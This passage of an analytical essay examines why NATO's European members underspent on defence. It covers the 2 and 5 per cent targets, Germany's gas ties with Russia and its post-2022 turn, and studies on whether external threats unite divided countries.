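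The financial crisis and then the euro crisis made it harder to increase defence spending. Latvia needed an emergency loan from the IMF and the European Union, and cut its defence budget severely. Britain, which was outside the euro, planned in 2010 to cut defence spending by about 8 per cent in real terms over four years. When NATO bombed Libya in 2011, several European air forces began to run short of munitions within weeks and relied on the United States for more.

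Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. At a summit in Wales that September, NATO leaders agreed that members spending less than 2 per cent of GDP on defence would aim to move towards that level within a decade. They also set a goal of spending at least a fifth of defence budgets on major equipment. Only three members met the 2 per cent guideline in 2014, and only seven did in 2022, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS.

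### Eleven years to reach 2 per cent

NATO's European members and Canada together spent 1.40 per cent of their GDP on defence in 2014 and about 2.3 per cent in 2025, the first year in which every member with armed forces reported spending at least 2 per cent. This came 19 years after the 2006 guideline and 11 years after the 2014 pledge, which had allowed 10, but only three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

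Most of the increase came after the invasion. Between 2014 and 2021, the group's defence spending as a share of GDP rose by about 0.03 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would not have reached 2 per cent until 2032. From 2021 to 2025 it rose about five times as fast. CSIS estimates that spending grew in real terms by 33 per cent from 2014 to 2022, or roughly 4 per cent a year, and by 54 per cent from 2022 to 2025, or roughly 15 per cent a year.

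If NATO's European members and Canada had together spent 2 per cent of GDP on defence every year from 2015 to 2024, they would have spent about $870 billion more than they did, in 2021 prices. This shortfall is nearly two and a half times what they spent in 2021.

Poland and the Baltic states raised defence spending much sooner than most of western Europe. Between 2014 and 2025, by NATO's June 2025 estimates, real defence spending rose 535 per cent in Lithuania, 383 per cent in Latvia, 255 per cent in Poland and 116 per cent in Estonia, which started from a higher level than the other two Baltic states. It rose 28 per cent in France and 30 per cent in Britain. It rose 97 per cent in Italy and 174 per cent in Spain, but much of each increase came in 2025, when Italy planned to spend 35 per cent more than the year before and Spain 43 per cent more.

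Some of these late increases were less substantial than they looked. Oxford Economics, a consultancy cited by Euronews (2026), attributes part of the 2025 rise to accounting rules. NATO counts payments when governments make them, so an advance payment raises that year's figure even if the weapons arrive years later. Italy planned to spend €12.6 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, but NATO's breakdown implies that only about €4.6 billion of this was for equipment. About €7.8 billion more came under "other", a category that includes operations and maintenance, which can make existing forces more effective but doesn't add new units.

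The claim that every NATO member spent at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence in 2025 relied partly on spending plans and turned out to be wrong. Once NATO had data on actual spending, it put Czechia at 1.86 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. NATO expects Slovenia to remain below 2 per cent in 2026, at 1.61.

More money has not yet produced more soldiers in the large western states either. Between 2021 and 2024, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain together raised real defence spending by about a fifth, but their armed forces shrank by about 11,500 people. They did buy more equipment. NATO members spent an average of 13 per cent of their defence budgets on equipment in 2014 and nearly 32 per cent in 2025.

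### The 5 per cent pledge and the Ankara summit

NATO members, under pressure from President Donald Trump, agreed at The Hague in June 2025 to replace the target of 2 per cent of GDP with one of 5 per cent by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, and up to 1.5 per cent is for related spending such as cyber defence and infrastructure. Spain negotiated an exemption.

The leaders met again in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) counts five members that meet the 3.5 per cent target for core defence and, separately, 17 that meet the guideline for related spending. The five are Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece, which is lowest at 3.65 per cent. Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) gave the correct target, but *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026), from the Austrian agency APA,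 wrongly reported that the five would meet the full 5 per cent target.

NATO expects the European members and Canada to spend a combined 2.53 per cent of GDP on defence in 2026. To reach 3.5 per cent by 2035, they would have to add only about 0.11 points a year, a slower rise than they have managed since 2021. But the increases vary widely between countries. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence?* (2026) reports that France is aiming for about 2.5 per cent by the end of the decade and that Spain has ruled out going above 2.1. France would then have to add a full point in five years to reach 3.5 per cent.

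Pressure from other members led some of the smaller countries to raise their planned spending. Nieuws.nl's *NAVO-uitgaven 2026* (2026) reports that Albania heard it might lose the right to host the next summit, and that both Albania and Czechia raised theirs just enough to pass 2 per cent. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, then said that his country would miss the target anyway, as Radio Prague International's *Czechia will miss NATO's 2% defence spending target this year, Babiš says* (2026) reported on the summit's last day.

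### Could Europe defend itself alone?

Whether Europe spent too little depends partly on what it could do without American help. In *Illusions of Autonomy* (2021), the political scientists Hugo Meijer and Stephen Brooks argued that if the United States withdrew completely, it would very likely be a long time before Europeans could build an independent defence.

One reason Meijer and Brooks give is that European governments disagree about what threatens them. During the Cold War, nearly all of them feared the Soviet Union most. After 1991, Poland and the Baltic states still worried mainly about Russia, while southern countries worried more about terrorism and instability across the Mediterranean. Meijer and Brooks call the result "strategic cacophony". Their other reason is that European forces lack expensive capabilities that the United States has long supplied, such as satellite intelligence,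 aerial refuelling and the command systems for a large war. These take many years to build, partly because their specialist operators need long training. Each problem makes the other worse, since governments that disagree about the enemy will also struggle to agree on what to buy.

The American political scientist Barry Posen had taken the opposite view in *Europe Can Defend Itself* (2020). He was answering a 2019 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, which imagined that the United States had left NATO and Russia had seized Lithuania and part of Poland. The IISS estimated that NATO's European members would need to invest $288 billion to $357 billion to win such a war, and that rebuilding their forces could take up to 20 years. Posen thought their existing forces could put up a creditable defence.

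Total spending supports Posen's argument. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated Russia's military spending in 2021 at about $66 billion, while NATO's European members and Canada spent $359 billion. Russian soldiers and weapons are cheaper, so the real advantage was much smaller than five to one. Europe also divides its money among some 30 forces, each with its own headquarters and often its own type of tank. Still, the IISS's higher estimate is less than half of the $870 billion by which these allies fell short of 2 per cent of GDP between 2015 and 2024, so that money, spent on the right things, could have closed many of the gaps.

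The war in Ukraine provides some evidence for both sides. Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 suggests that the IISS scenario may have overrated the Russian army. But the European Union delivered on time only about half of the million artillery shells it had promised Ukraine within a year, the sort of shortage Meijer and Brooks had in mind.

European threat perceptions have converged in some ways and diverged in others. Finland and Sweden gave up neutrality to join NATO, and almost every member now spends more on defence. Yet the gap between the shares of GDP that Poland and Spain spend on defence has grown from less than one percentage point in 2014 to more than two and a half. Posen could reply that Spain would take Russia more seriously if the Americans left, but nobody can test that while they remain.

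Strategic cacophony resembles the lack of elite consensus in Schweller's theory, but the disagreement is between countries. Spanish leaders may agree that Russia is a distant problem, while Polish leaders agree that it is an urgent one. Even if every country had consensus at home, Europe as a whole would still respond weakly.

### Why the response took so long

The cuts of the 1990s were nonbalancing, and the low threat explains them well. That explanation is weaker after Georgia, and it can hardly account for real spending growth of only 4 per cent a year after Crimea.

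Distance from Russia explains much of the difference in defence spending between countries. But Hungary, Slovakia and Romania all border Ukraine, and none of them has come close to Polish levels. Romania's spending fell as a share of GDP in 2022 and 2023. In Hungary and Slovakia, the prime ministers of the time, Viktor Orbán and Robert Fico, argued for accommodating Russia. A government's beliefs about Russia seem to matter as well as its distance from it.

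Free-riding is the main rival to domestic politics as an explanation for low European defence spending. An ally that enjoys American protection whether it spends 1 per cent of GDP or 2 has little reason to choose 2. In 1966 the American economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a large country gains so much from defending an alliance that it will do so even if others contribute little, so small members tend to pay less than their share. The smallest members near Russia now spend the highest shares of GDP, which contradicts the simple version of this argument. Estonia may spend more because American protection might arrive too late, while Portugal has much less to worry about.

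Spending by NATO's European members and Canada grew by about 8 per cent in real terms in 2023 and 15 per cent in 2024, excluding Finland and Sweden in the years they joined. These increases came before Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the main cause was probably fear of Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, rather than fear of losing American protection. Trump's threat during the 2024 campaign not to protect allies who spent too little may also have contributed.

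The pattern changed in 2025, when ten NATO members, including Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain, reported defence spending between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent of GDP. Ten separate assessments of the Russian army would be very unlikely to lead to such similar spending levels. Most of these governments were evidently spending what they had to in order to keep American protection, and they could have done so earlier. This is the best evidence that free-riding had kept their spending down.

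Domestic politics explains some differences in spending that distance from Russia and free-riding can't. In 2014 Estonia spent about twice as large a share of GDP on defence as Latvia or Lithuania, although all three countries border Russia, rely on the same ally and had recently been through deep recessions. Estonia's main parties had agreed on a goal of 2 per cent and largely stuck to it, which fits Schweller's argument about elite consensus. Latvia had less choice because of its bailout. The comparison does not support Schweller's argument about social cohesion, however, because ethnic Russians make up about a quarter of the population in Estonia and Latvia but only about a twentieth in Lithuania, which spent the least.

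Poland also shows that consensus on a threat can matter more than general cohesion. Its two main parties have fought bitterly over the courts, the media and abortion, but both wanted to rearm. The build-up continued after the government changed in December 2023.

Britain and France fit the theory less well. French governments have lacked a parliamentary majority since 2022, and two prime ministers lost office over their budgets in 2024 and 2025. British voters gave Labour a majority of more than 150 seats in 2024. If regime vulnerability were decisive, Britain should have rearmed much faster, but the two countries' real spending has grown at almost the same rate since 2014. Spain fits even less well. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, could not pass a new annual budget and had a coalition partner that opposed rearmament, but in April 2025 he announced more than €10 billion of extra defence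 spending without a parliamentary vote. A weak government can apparently increase defence spending if the pressure is strong enough and it can avoid asking parliament.

Debt may be the problem that Britain and France share. Janes, a defence intelligence company, expects real spending growth among the members other than the United States to slow from an average of 10 per cent a year between 2022 and 2026 to low single digits by 2030. It lists tight budgets, uneven political will and higher borrowing costs among the causes. The National reports that Britain's latest defence package of £15 billion still leaves a significant funding gap. In February 2026, a Financial Times report featured in RUSI's *UK military spending set to account for smaller share of GDP* (2026) said that British military spending was due to fall as a share of GDP in 2027–28. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026*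 (2026) links part of EU members' projected 9 per cent rise in spending in 2026 to cheap EU loans and looser deficit rules.

The effect of debt on defence spending is hard to separate from that of distance from Russia, because the countries near Russia generally owe less. Estonia's public debt is about a quarter of its GDP, and Italy's is well over 130 per cent. Greece, however, spent 2.24 per cent of GDP on defence in 2014 because it feared Turkey, despite a debt crisis much worse than anything France faces now. More than three-quarters of the defence budget went on pay and pensions, so Greece was partly protecting jobs. Still, a heavily indebted state can evidently keep defence spending high if its leaders believe in the threat, so debt seems to be more a reason to delay rearmament than a barrier to it.

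Elections can have the same effect. Babiš won the Czech election of October 2025 after promising to put living standards ahead of arms. But he took office only that December, so the Czech shortfall in 2025 cannot be mainly his doing. The previous government, one of Ukraine's firmest supporters, also spent less than it had reported.

Fear of Russia and American pressure therefore explain the timing better than domestic division does. Domestic politics did more to determine how far each government went once it had decided to act.

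The American guarantee may have made greater European efforts unnecessary, in which case low European defence spending was not underbalancing. Between 2014 and 2022 the United States kept tens of thousands of troops in Europe and Russia did not attack a NATO member, so Spain's or Italy's restraint was arguably successful buck-passing. This restraint did not protect Ukraine, but Ukraine was not an ally, and its western neighbours had never promised to fight for it.

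That defence of buck-passing is now much weaker. In June 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of US forces in Europe, and Euronews' *NATO leaders to affirm record defence spending as US plans drawdown* (2026) reported plans for a withdrawal as the leaders gathered in Ankara. If the Americans leave, European efforts will become essential in Schweller's sense, and forces that take ten years to build will not be ready. Some states would still be tempted to free-ride. Spain, for example, would still have Poland and Germany between itself and Russia, and could more safely spend less as Poland spent more.

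## German ties with Russia from 1991 and the turn after 2022

For most of the three decades before 2022, Germany, like much of western Europe, spent little on defence. It also came to buy more than half of its gas from Russia. This behaviour is hard for Schweller to explain, because he expects underbalancing mainly from divided countries with weak governments. Germany had only three chancellors between 1990 and late 2021, its main parties broadly agreed about Russia, and it could easily have paid for a larger army.

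### Change through trade

German policy towards Russia grew out of Ostpolitik ("eastern policy"), which the Social Democrat Willy Brandt pursued as West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974. Earlier governments had tried to isolate communist East Germany by refusing to recognise it. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr had argued in 1963 that nobody could take East Germany out of the Soviet sphere of influence, so trying to overthrow its government was hopeless. He wanted to deal with Moscow directly, accept the borders of 1945 and let closer contact gradually change the communist states. Brandt's treaties of the early 1970s put much of this into practice.

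Trade was one of the few things West Germany could offer. Under a 1970 contract, German firms supplied steel pipes for Soviet gas pipelines, German banks financed them, and the Soviet Union paid with gas. In *Dead or dormant?*, Klinke (2025) considers this energy partnership the most lasting legacy of Ostpolitik.

By 1991 Germany was united, so the policy needed a new purpose. German leaders hoped that trade would make Russia more democratic and peaceful, an idea they summed up as "change through trade". Contact with Western firms was supposed to create Russian managers and investors who wanted reliable courts and good relations with Europe. Trade was also supposed to make the Russian government hesitate to start a war, because it could lose its best customers.

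Gas exports to Germany were a poor way to build a new middle class in Russia. Pipelines employ few people, and the seller was state-controlled Gazprom, so much of the money went to the government and its allies. For the trade to restrain Moscow, Russia needed to have more to lose from a break than Germany did. But Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship, and could not have replaced Russian gas within a few months. *Assessing the Zeitenwende* (Deni and Rathke, 2025) concludes that the trade became an "asymmetric dependency" and did not restrain Moscow.

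Ostpolitik was also originally paired with a strong defence. Klinke cites the journalist Sabine Adler, who points out that West Germany spent more than 3 per cent of GDP on defence under Brandt. Later governments continued to trade with Moscow but cut the army.

### Pipelines, trade and gas storage

The figures in this table are approximate. Trade means imports plus exports.

| | 2000 | 2012 | 2015 | 2021 | 2024 |
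|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German trade with Russia (billion euros) | 21 | 80 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Russian share of German gas imports (%) | 45 | 40 | 35 | 55 | 0 by pipeline |
| German defence spending (% of GDP) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Russia was never a very large market for German exporters. It took about 3.5 per cent of their sales at the peak in 2012 and about 2 per cent in 2021, when Germany traded more than twice as much with Poland as with Russia. Gas mattered much more, because German factories and about half of German homes depended on it.

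Gerhard Schröder, the Social Democratic chancellor, backed the first Nord Stream pipeline in September 2005, days before the election that ended his chancellorship. Within months he accepted a post with the pipeline company, in which Gazprom held a majority stake. The pipeline opened in 2011 and ran under the Baltic Sea, bypassing Poland and Ukraine. It could carry 55 billion cubic metres of gas a year, about 60 per cent of what Germany used.

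In 2015 the German chemical company BASF gave Gazprom its gas trading and storage business in exchange for a share of Siberian gas fields. The business included Rehden, the largest gas storage site in western Europe, with about a fifth of Germany's storage capacity. The German government did not block the deal. In the winter before the invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom left Rehden almost empty.

Germany fell far short of NATO's 2 per cent guideline. Meeting it every year from 2015 to 2021 would have cost about €165 billion more than Germany spent. On the day of the invasion, the head of the German army, Alfons Mais, wrote that his force was "more or less bare".

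### What Germany did after Georgia and Crimea

Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 changed German policy very little. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the Social Democratic foreign minister, had called for a "European Ostpolitik" that March and offered Russia a "partnership for modernisation" in May. Germany continued both after the war. In 2011 the German arms company Rheinmetall signed a contract to build a training centre for the Russian army. Germany suspended conscription the same year.

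Germany responded to the annexation of Crimea in 2014 more than Klinke suggests when he writes that even this brought no fundamental change, though he is right about energy. Chancellor Angela Merkel helped persuade the European Union to restrict lending to Russian banks, trade in arms and exports of oil technology. She kept the sanctions in place for years, although several other governments disliked them. German exports to Russia fell from about €36 billion in 2013 to €22 billion in 2015, though the collapse of the oil price and the rouble accounts for much of the fall. The government stopped Rheinmetall's training centre, and from 2017 Germany led a NATO battalion in Lithuania with several hundred of its own soldiers.

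The sanctions did not cover gas. In September 2015, eighteen months after Russia annexed Crimea, Gazprom and five Western companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, which would double the capacity of the Baltic route. Poland, Ukraine, the Baltic states and the United States objected. Merkel's government called the pipeline a commercial project, and German authorities approved its construction in early 2018. That April, Merkel conceded that it also had a political side. American sanctions delayed the work, but Gazprom finished the pipeline in September 2021. Germany had approved a pipeline that would increase its dependence on Russia while it was sending soldiers to Lithuania to deter Russia.

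Nord Stream 2 also weakened the argument that trade prevents war. While Russian gas had to cross Ukraine to reach Europe, a war there would endanger Gazprom's own exports. The two Baltic pipelines could together carry 110 billion cubic metres a year, more than Germany's whole consumption, so Russia would need Ukraine much less for gas transit. German policy therefore gave Russia less reason to leave Ukraine alone, even though it tied Russia more closely to Germany.

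*No More Illusions?* (2024), by Stefan Meister of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), argues that Germany's growing dependence on Russian gas after 2014 helped invite Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Vladimir Putin may well have expected a weak German response. But he invaded before Nord Stream 2 had delivered any gas, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much Germany influenced his decision.

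### Why the policy outlived Crimea

Business and party interests partly explain Germany's ties with Russia. Klinke describes a network of politicians, executives and lobbyists who profited from trade with Russia, with Schröder at its centre. The German Eastern Business Association, which represents firms trading with the region, was still defending energy ties in February 2022. In 2021 the Social Democratic government of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the state where the pipelines come ashore, set up a foundation to help finish Nord Stream 2, with €20 million from the pipeline company.

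Merkel, however, imposed sanctions in 2014 even though business lobbied against them, which suggests that business didn't control the policy. Party loyalty can't explain her policy either, because her Christian Democrats had originally opposed Ostpolitik. Economic interests best explain why Germany left gas out of the sanctions, since cheap energy helped even firms with no other business in Russia.

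The belief that economic ties with Russia promoted peace had wider support. Dembinski and Spanger (2025) write in *The Future of NATO* that most German decision-makers held it for decades. They had some evidence. The Soviet Union had delivered gas reliably through the worst crises of the 1980s, and many Germans credited Ostpolitik with helping to end the Cold War, though Bahr and Brandt could never prove it. New evidence did not necessarily change their minds. When Russia cut off gas to Ukraine in 2006 and 2009, Poles concluded that Russia was a dangerous supplier, while many Germans concluded that Ukraine was an unreliable route.

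Merkel said in June 2022 that she had never expected trade to change Putin, only to preserve some connection with a nuclear power. She had an obvious reason to say so after the invasion, but her support for sanctions makes the claim fairly believable. Some German leaders apparently held a more modest belief than the slogan implied, which was that Russia might be hostile but would not risk its gas trade for a large war.

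The memory of the Second World War made it harder to treat Russia as an enemy. About 26 million Soviet citizens died in the war, and in 2021 Steinmeier, by then Germany's president, mentioned the Soviet dead when defending Nord Stream 2. Millions of the dead were Ukrainians, whom German politicians mentioned much less often. Löfflmann and Riemann (2025) argue in *‘If I could turn back time’* that memories of Nazi aggression also made military restraint part of Germany's national identity. But West Germany had a large conscript army under Brandt, when those memories were fresher, so memory must have combined with something else, most likely the belief after 1991 that the danger had passed.

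American protection helps to explain Germany's small army, as it does elsewhere in western Europe, but it does not explain the gas policy. A government that cared most about keeping that protection should have been reluctant to approve a pipeline that both American parties opposed.

Klinke's explanation is less flattering than naivety. He argues that Ostpolitik always reflected a wish to deal directly with great powers, secure raw materials and gain some independence from Washington, with little regard for the smaller countries in between. In the 1980s leading Social Democrats favoured stability under Poland's communist government over the opposition trade union Solidarity. In 1998 Bahr wanted Germany to veto NATO enlargement. If Klinke is right, some German leaders understood the danger to Ukraine better than they now admit but chose to put good relations with Russia ahead of Ukraine's security.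 The policy would still have been a mistake by Germany's own standards, because the war ended its supply of cheap gas and left it facing a more dangerous Russia.

### A united country that got it wrong

Judged by Schweller's four domestic causes, Germany before 2022 looks like a country that should have balanced well. Its leadership was cohesive. Merkel governed for 16 years, 12 of them in coalition with her main rivals, the Social Democrats. People paid their taxes, and no separatist movement or rebellion threatened the state. The government ran balanced federal budgets from 2014 to 2019 and could have bought tanks and built a gas terminal.

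Schweller's definition of the remaining cause, elite consensus, can be read in two ways. As E-International Relations quotes him, it concerns agreement or disagreement "about the nature and extent of the threat". German leaders largely agreed that Russia was difficult but manageable. On one reading, this was a consensus, and his theory fails to predict their weak response.

A stricter reading of consensus requires leaders to agree that a threat exists. German leaders did not agree on that, so Schweller could say they lacked the necessary consensus and Germany underbalanced as expected. He also lists failing to recognise a danger as a form of underbalancing. This defence keeps the prediction correct but makes the concept much less useful, because it puts a cabinet split over a threat in the same category as one that unanimously sees none.

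These are different problems, and cabinet records should show ministers arguing in the first case and agreeing in the second. The stricter reading also explains very little, since it amounts to the claim that states don't respond to threats they don't see, which any realist would accept. A divided society or a weak government doesn't explain why German leaders thought as they did, which is the interesting question.

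The definition can therefore cover the German case, but the theory doesn't explain it. It seems better to treat consensus on a wrong assessment as a separate cause of underbalancing.

When leaders agree on a wrong assessment of a threat, the state should respond after a long delay but then change course quickly. Take Norland, the invented country with six army divisions and a hostile neighbour. Suppose its ministers all believe that Sarn, which sells Norland most of its coal, would never attack a good customer. The army stays at six divisions, just as it did when parliament could not agree on a tax. If Sarn then invades a third country, the united Norland can pass a new defence budget within weeks, while a divided Norland would still be arguing about the tax.

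Germany's assessment of Russia was reasonable in the 1990s, when Russia was weak, and can fairly be called a serious mistake only later, certainly after Russia annexed Crimea. The consensus also had dissenters. The Greens opposed Nord Stream 2, and in December 2021 the Social Democrat Nils Schmid wrote that dialogue with Russia had achieved little. Critics in Germany were allowed to speak, unlike those in Paraguay under López, but they did not set policy. Bahr, meanwhile, kept an office at his party's headquarters until 2015 and advised successive leaders from there.

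*Realismus als Theorie und Heuristik* (2023) notes that the invasion shocked much of German political science as well as politics, and that realism is underrepresented in German research. More realists would not necessarily have led academics to challenge the politicians. On 7 February 2022, 17 days before the invasion, Stephen Walt, the American realist who argued that states balance against threats, published an article headlined "The Gold Medal for Foreign Policy Goes to Germany".

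### The turn after the invasion

Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Three days later Olaf Scholz, the Social Democrat who had succeeded Merkel, told parliament that Europe had reached a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point. He announced a €100 billion special fund for the armed forces and promised to spend more than 2 per cent of GDP on defence. Germany had already suspended Nord Stream 2, and it now agreed to send weapons to Ukraine.

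Scholz's three-party coalition had been in office for less than three months when Russia invaded Ukraine, yet it did much more to counter Russia than Merkel's government had. If division had been the main obstacle, the coalition should have done less. It did more because the invasion had changed what German leaders believed about Russia, while the country's institutions stayed the same. This is good evidence that a shared misjudgement had held Germany back.

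Voters changed their minds quickly too. Shortly before the invasion, three in five Germans opposed military aid to Ukraine. Support for sending heavy weapons then rose from 31 per cent in March to 56 per cent in April, according to polls cited by Klinke. Earlier governments may have overestimated how firmly the public would resist a tougher policy, though no speech could have changed public opinion as much as the invasion did.

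Russia did at least as much as Germany to end the gas trade. Scholz resisted a ban on Russian gas in the spring of 2022 because he feared a deep recession. Gazprom cut deliveries through Nord Stream 1 in June and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes in September. Russia still supplied about 22 per cent of Germany's gas imports in 2022 as a whole.

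Deni and Rathke are right that Germany then replaced Russian gas impressively fast. It opened its first terminal for liquefied gas at Wilhelmshaven that December, nationalised Gazprom's German subsidiary and required companies to fill their gas stores before winter. The government also set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and firms from high prices, twice the size of the special fund for the army. The break was nearly complete, but in 2024 the nationalised company was still bringing Russian liquefied gas into France under a contract it had inherited.

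Military help for Ukraine came more slowly. Germany became the second-largest donor after the United States, but it sent Leopard tanks only after the Americans had agreed to send their own, and Scholz refused to supply Taurus cruise missiles. In the Taiwanese master's thesis *德國在俄烏戰爭中的外交政策變化研究*, Lin (2024) attributes this caution to public opinion, party politics and Germany's strategic culture. This fits Schweller's argument better than the years before 2022 do, because disagreements among German leaders about how to respond began to matter once they agreed that Russia was dangerous. Scholz also had a respectable reason to hesitate, because he feared a direct war between NATO and Russia.

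### The debt rule and the 2027 budget

The special fund was a temporary way around a rule in the German constitution. Since 2009 the rule had limited the federal government's structural deficit, meaning borrowing not caused by a recession, to 0.35 per cent of GDP. In November 2024 Scholz's coalition collapsed in a dispute over whether to suspend the limit, partly to pay for aid to Ukraine. Early in 2025 Deni and Rathke warned that the fund would run out in 2027, and that governments had been unwilling since 2014 to raise the regular defence budget enough to replace it.

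The Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz won the election of February 2025 after opposing a quick change to the constitutional limit on borrowing, but he reversed his position within days. President Trump had just quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president at the White House, and Germans could no longer be confident of American protection. On 18 March parliament voted by 513 to 207 to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit. The outgoing parliament took the vote because changing the constitution requires a two-thirds majority, and in the new parliament the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left Party would together have enough seats to block it.

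Under the exemption, the government has to fit only about €45 billion of defence spending, or one per cent of German GDP, within the usual borrowing limit and can borrow for the rest. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Germany's Defense Shift* (2026), Merz promised to build the strongest conventional army in Europe.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026, after what taz's *Höchststand bei Verteidigungsausgaben* (2026) describes as months of wrangling within the coalition. The vote was 316 to 260 (corrected count in *Bundestag beschließt Haushalt*, 2026), and the upper house was due to consider the budget in December. The regular defence budget rises by about a third to €109.7 billion, more than twice its 2021 level. The special fund adds roughly €30 billion (Höller, *German defense minister sees smooth sailing in parliament*, 2026). Aid to Ukraine and other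 items bring the total to €150.9 billion, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (包, *2027年预算案在德国联邦议院过关 多数民众反对*, 2026). That is a little over 3 per cent of GDP, about the same share as under Brandt.

By borrowing, the government has avoided much of the usual fight over who pays for rearmament. New federal borrowing in 2027 totals €210.4 billion, and interest will cost the core budget €41.4 billion. A poll of 1,245 voters in the same Xinhua report found 59 per cent against the budget and 35 per cent for it. The question covered the whole budget, including pensions and debt, so the result is weak evidence about support for the army. It still suggests that taxpayers may be less patient once they have to cover the cost.

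German politicians have so far found it much easier to borrow money for the armed forces than to conscript voters' children. Deni and Rathke doubted that the armed forces would reach even their old target of 203,000 soldiers. Germany introduced a new military service law in 2026, but service remains voluntary unless parliament decides otherwise.

### Is the break complete?

Several scholars doubt that German thinking has changed as much as German spending. DGAP saw no real shift in mindset or strategy by November 2024, only a series of reactions to crises. Löfflmann and Riemann find that the change remains incremental and that the memory of German militarism still constrains it. Dembinski and Spanger add that some Germans mainly fear that arming Ukraine could lead to nuclear war, while others mainly fear that a Russian victory would lead to an attack on NATO.

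Klinke thinks Ostpolitik may survive in opposition. The AfD wants to lift sanctions and repair the Nord Stream pipelines, and its foreign policy spokesman told Klinke that its policy was "almost identical" to Bahr's. Some Social Democrats also remain attached to the old approach. In June 2025 Rolf Mützenich, the party's former leader in parliament, signed a manifesto calling for renewed talks with Russia.

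These doubts are reasonable, but Germany's later actions have answered some of them. Klinke finished his article in late 2024 and wrote that a key sign of lasting change would be whether Germany exempted defence from the debt rule. Germany did so within four months. It is also stationing a brigade of more than 4,000 soldiers in Lithuania, its first permanent deployment in eastern Europe since the Second World War. Neither step proves that politicians have given up hoping for cheap Russian gas, but both would be expensive or awkward to undo.

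The AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote in 2025, twice its share in 2021. A government that included the party could cut defence spending or try to resume trade with Russia, but it could not easily restore the old borrowing limit, because that would also take a two-thirds majority in parliament.

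## Surveys and experiments on whether threats unite divided countries

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed German policy within days, but German leaders had mostly agreed with each other beforehand. The effect of a threat on a country whose parties are already at odds is less clear. If the threat unites them, underbalancing should largely correct itself, but if it gives them another thing to disagree about, the country may not strengthen itself in time.

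### An old claim and its condition

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". His German contemporary Georg Simmel argued that a group at peace can leave a lot to its local branches but has to centralise and concentrate its energies once a struggle breaks out, according to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of later research, adds that conflict with outsiders seems to affect the emotional bonds between members and encourage them to make sacrifices for the group.

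Lewis Coser, who developed Simmel's ideas, argued that a threat unites a group only if its members already think the group worth preserving and see the threat as aimed at all of them. Schweller's theory relies on this condition. The French conservatives who feared the Popular Front at least as much as Hitler barely met it.

Whether a threat unites a country also depends on the kind of quarrel dividing it. Coser (1956) argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* that a society can live with many disputes if they divide people along different lines, because opponents in one dispute may be allies in another. Disputes that all separate the same two camps are much more dangerous. Coser also warned that groups in constant struggle tolerate little dissent and tend to split or drive dissenters out. Some wartime unity therefore reflects only the absence of dissenters, as in Paraguay under López.

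A fair test of Coser's condition has to measure how divided a country is before a threat appears. Otherwise, researchers could conclude that any country that united must have been cohesive all along.

### Myrick's three tests in the United States

Many scholars have blamed American polarisation on the loss of the Soviet enemy. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick pointed out that comparing the Cold War with the years since can't settle whether they are right, because southern states moved to the Republicans and party discipline in Congress tightened over the same period. Myrick looked at individual crises instead.

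A threat could reduce division in two ways. It could give people information that leads them to agree about the enemy, which resembles Schweller's elite consensus. Or it could remind them that they are all Americans, so that they dislike the other party less, which is closer to cohesion.

For the first test, Myrick identified 71 crises that 30 countries triggered for the United States between 1873 and 2015, and collected the speeches in Congress that mentioned those countries. Myrick then used a computer program to predict each speaker's party from the words. If the program does no better than a coin toss, the two parties are talking about the country in the same way. The program was about one percentage point less accurate during a crisis with a country than at other times for the same country. That difference disappeared when Myrick compared different countries within the same session of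 Congress. Most of the apparent unity came from a handful of crises before 1940, and recent crises have coincided with slightly more division.

Speeches are imperfect evidence, since two parties can talk differently about Iran and still vote for the same defence budget. But votes are too rare to use. Between 2000 and 2015, Congress held 18 recorded votes relating to North Korea, while its members made 4,468 speeches mentioning it.

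Myrick's second test used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between the two parties' ratings of the president. During a crisis, the gap narrowed by the equivalent of about three or four in every hundred opposition voters switching from disapproval to approval. Half of this effect had disappeared by the next survey, usually a week or two later. An election year widened the gap by more than a crisis narrowed it. Crises that turned violent had somewhat larger and longer effects.

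The attacks of September 2001 brought the parties together, but within two years both of Myrick's measures of division had reached their highest levels up to then. American military spending rose steeply in the same years, so a country can evidently become more divided while it arms.

The third test was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth of them read nothing. The rest read a short report, based on a real intelligence assessment, about China's growing military power, spying and ability to attack power grids. Half of these readers were told that the report came from nonpartisan experts, and the other half that it came from the Trump administration.

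When the report came from experts, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether China was a threat was about a third as large as among people who had read nothing. When the same report came from the Trump administration, the gap was twice as large as among those who had read nothing, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not.

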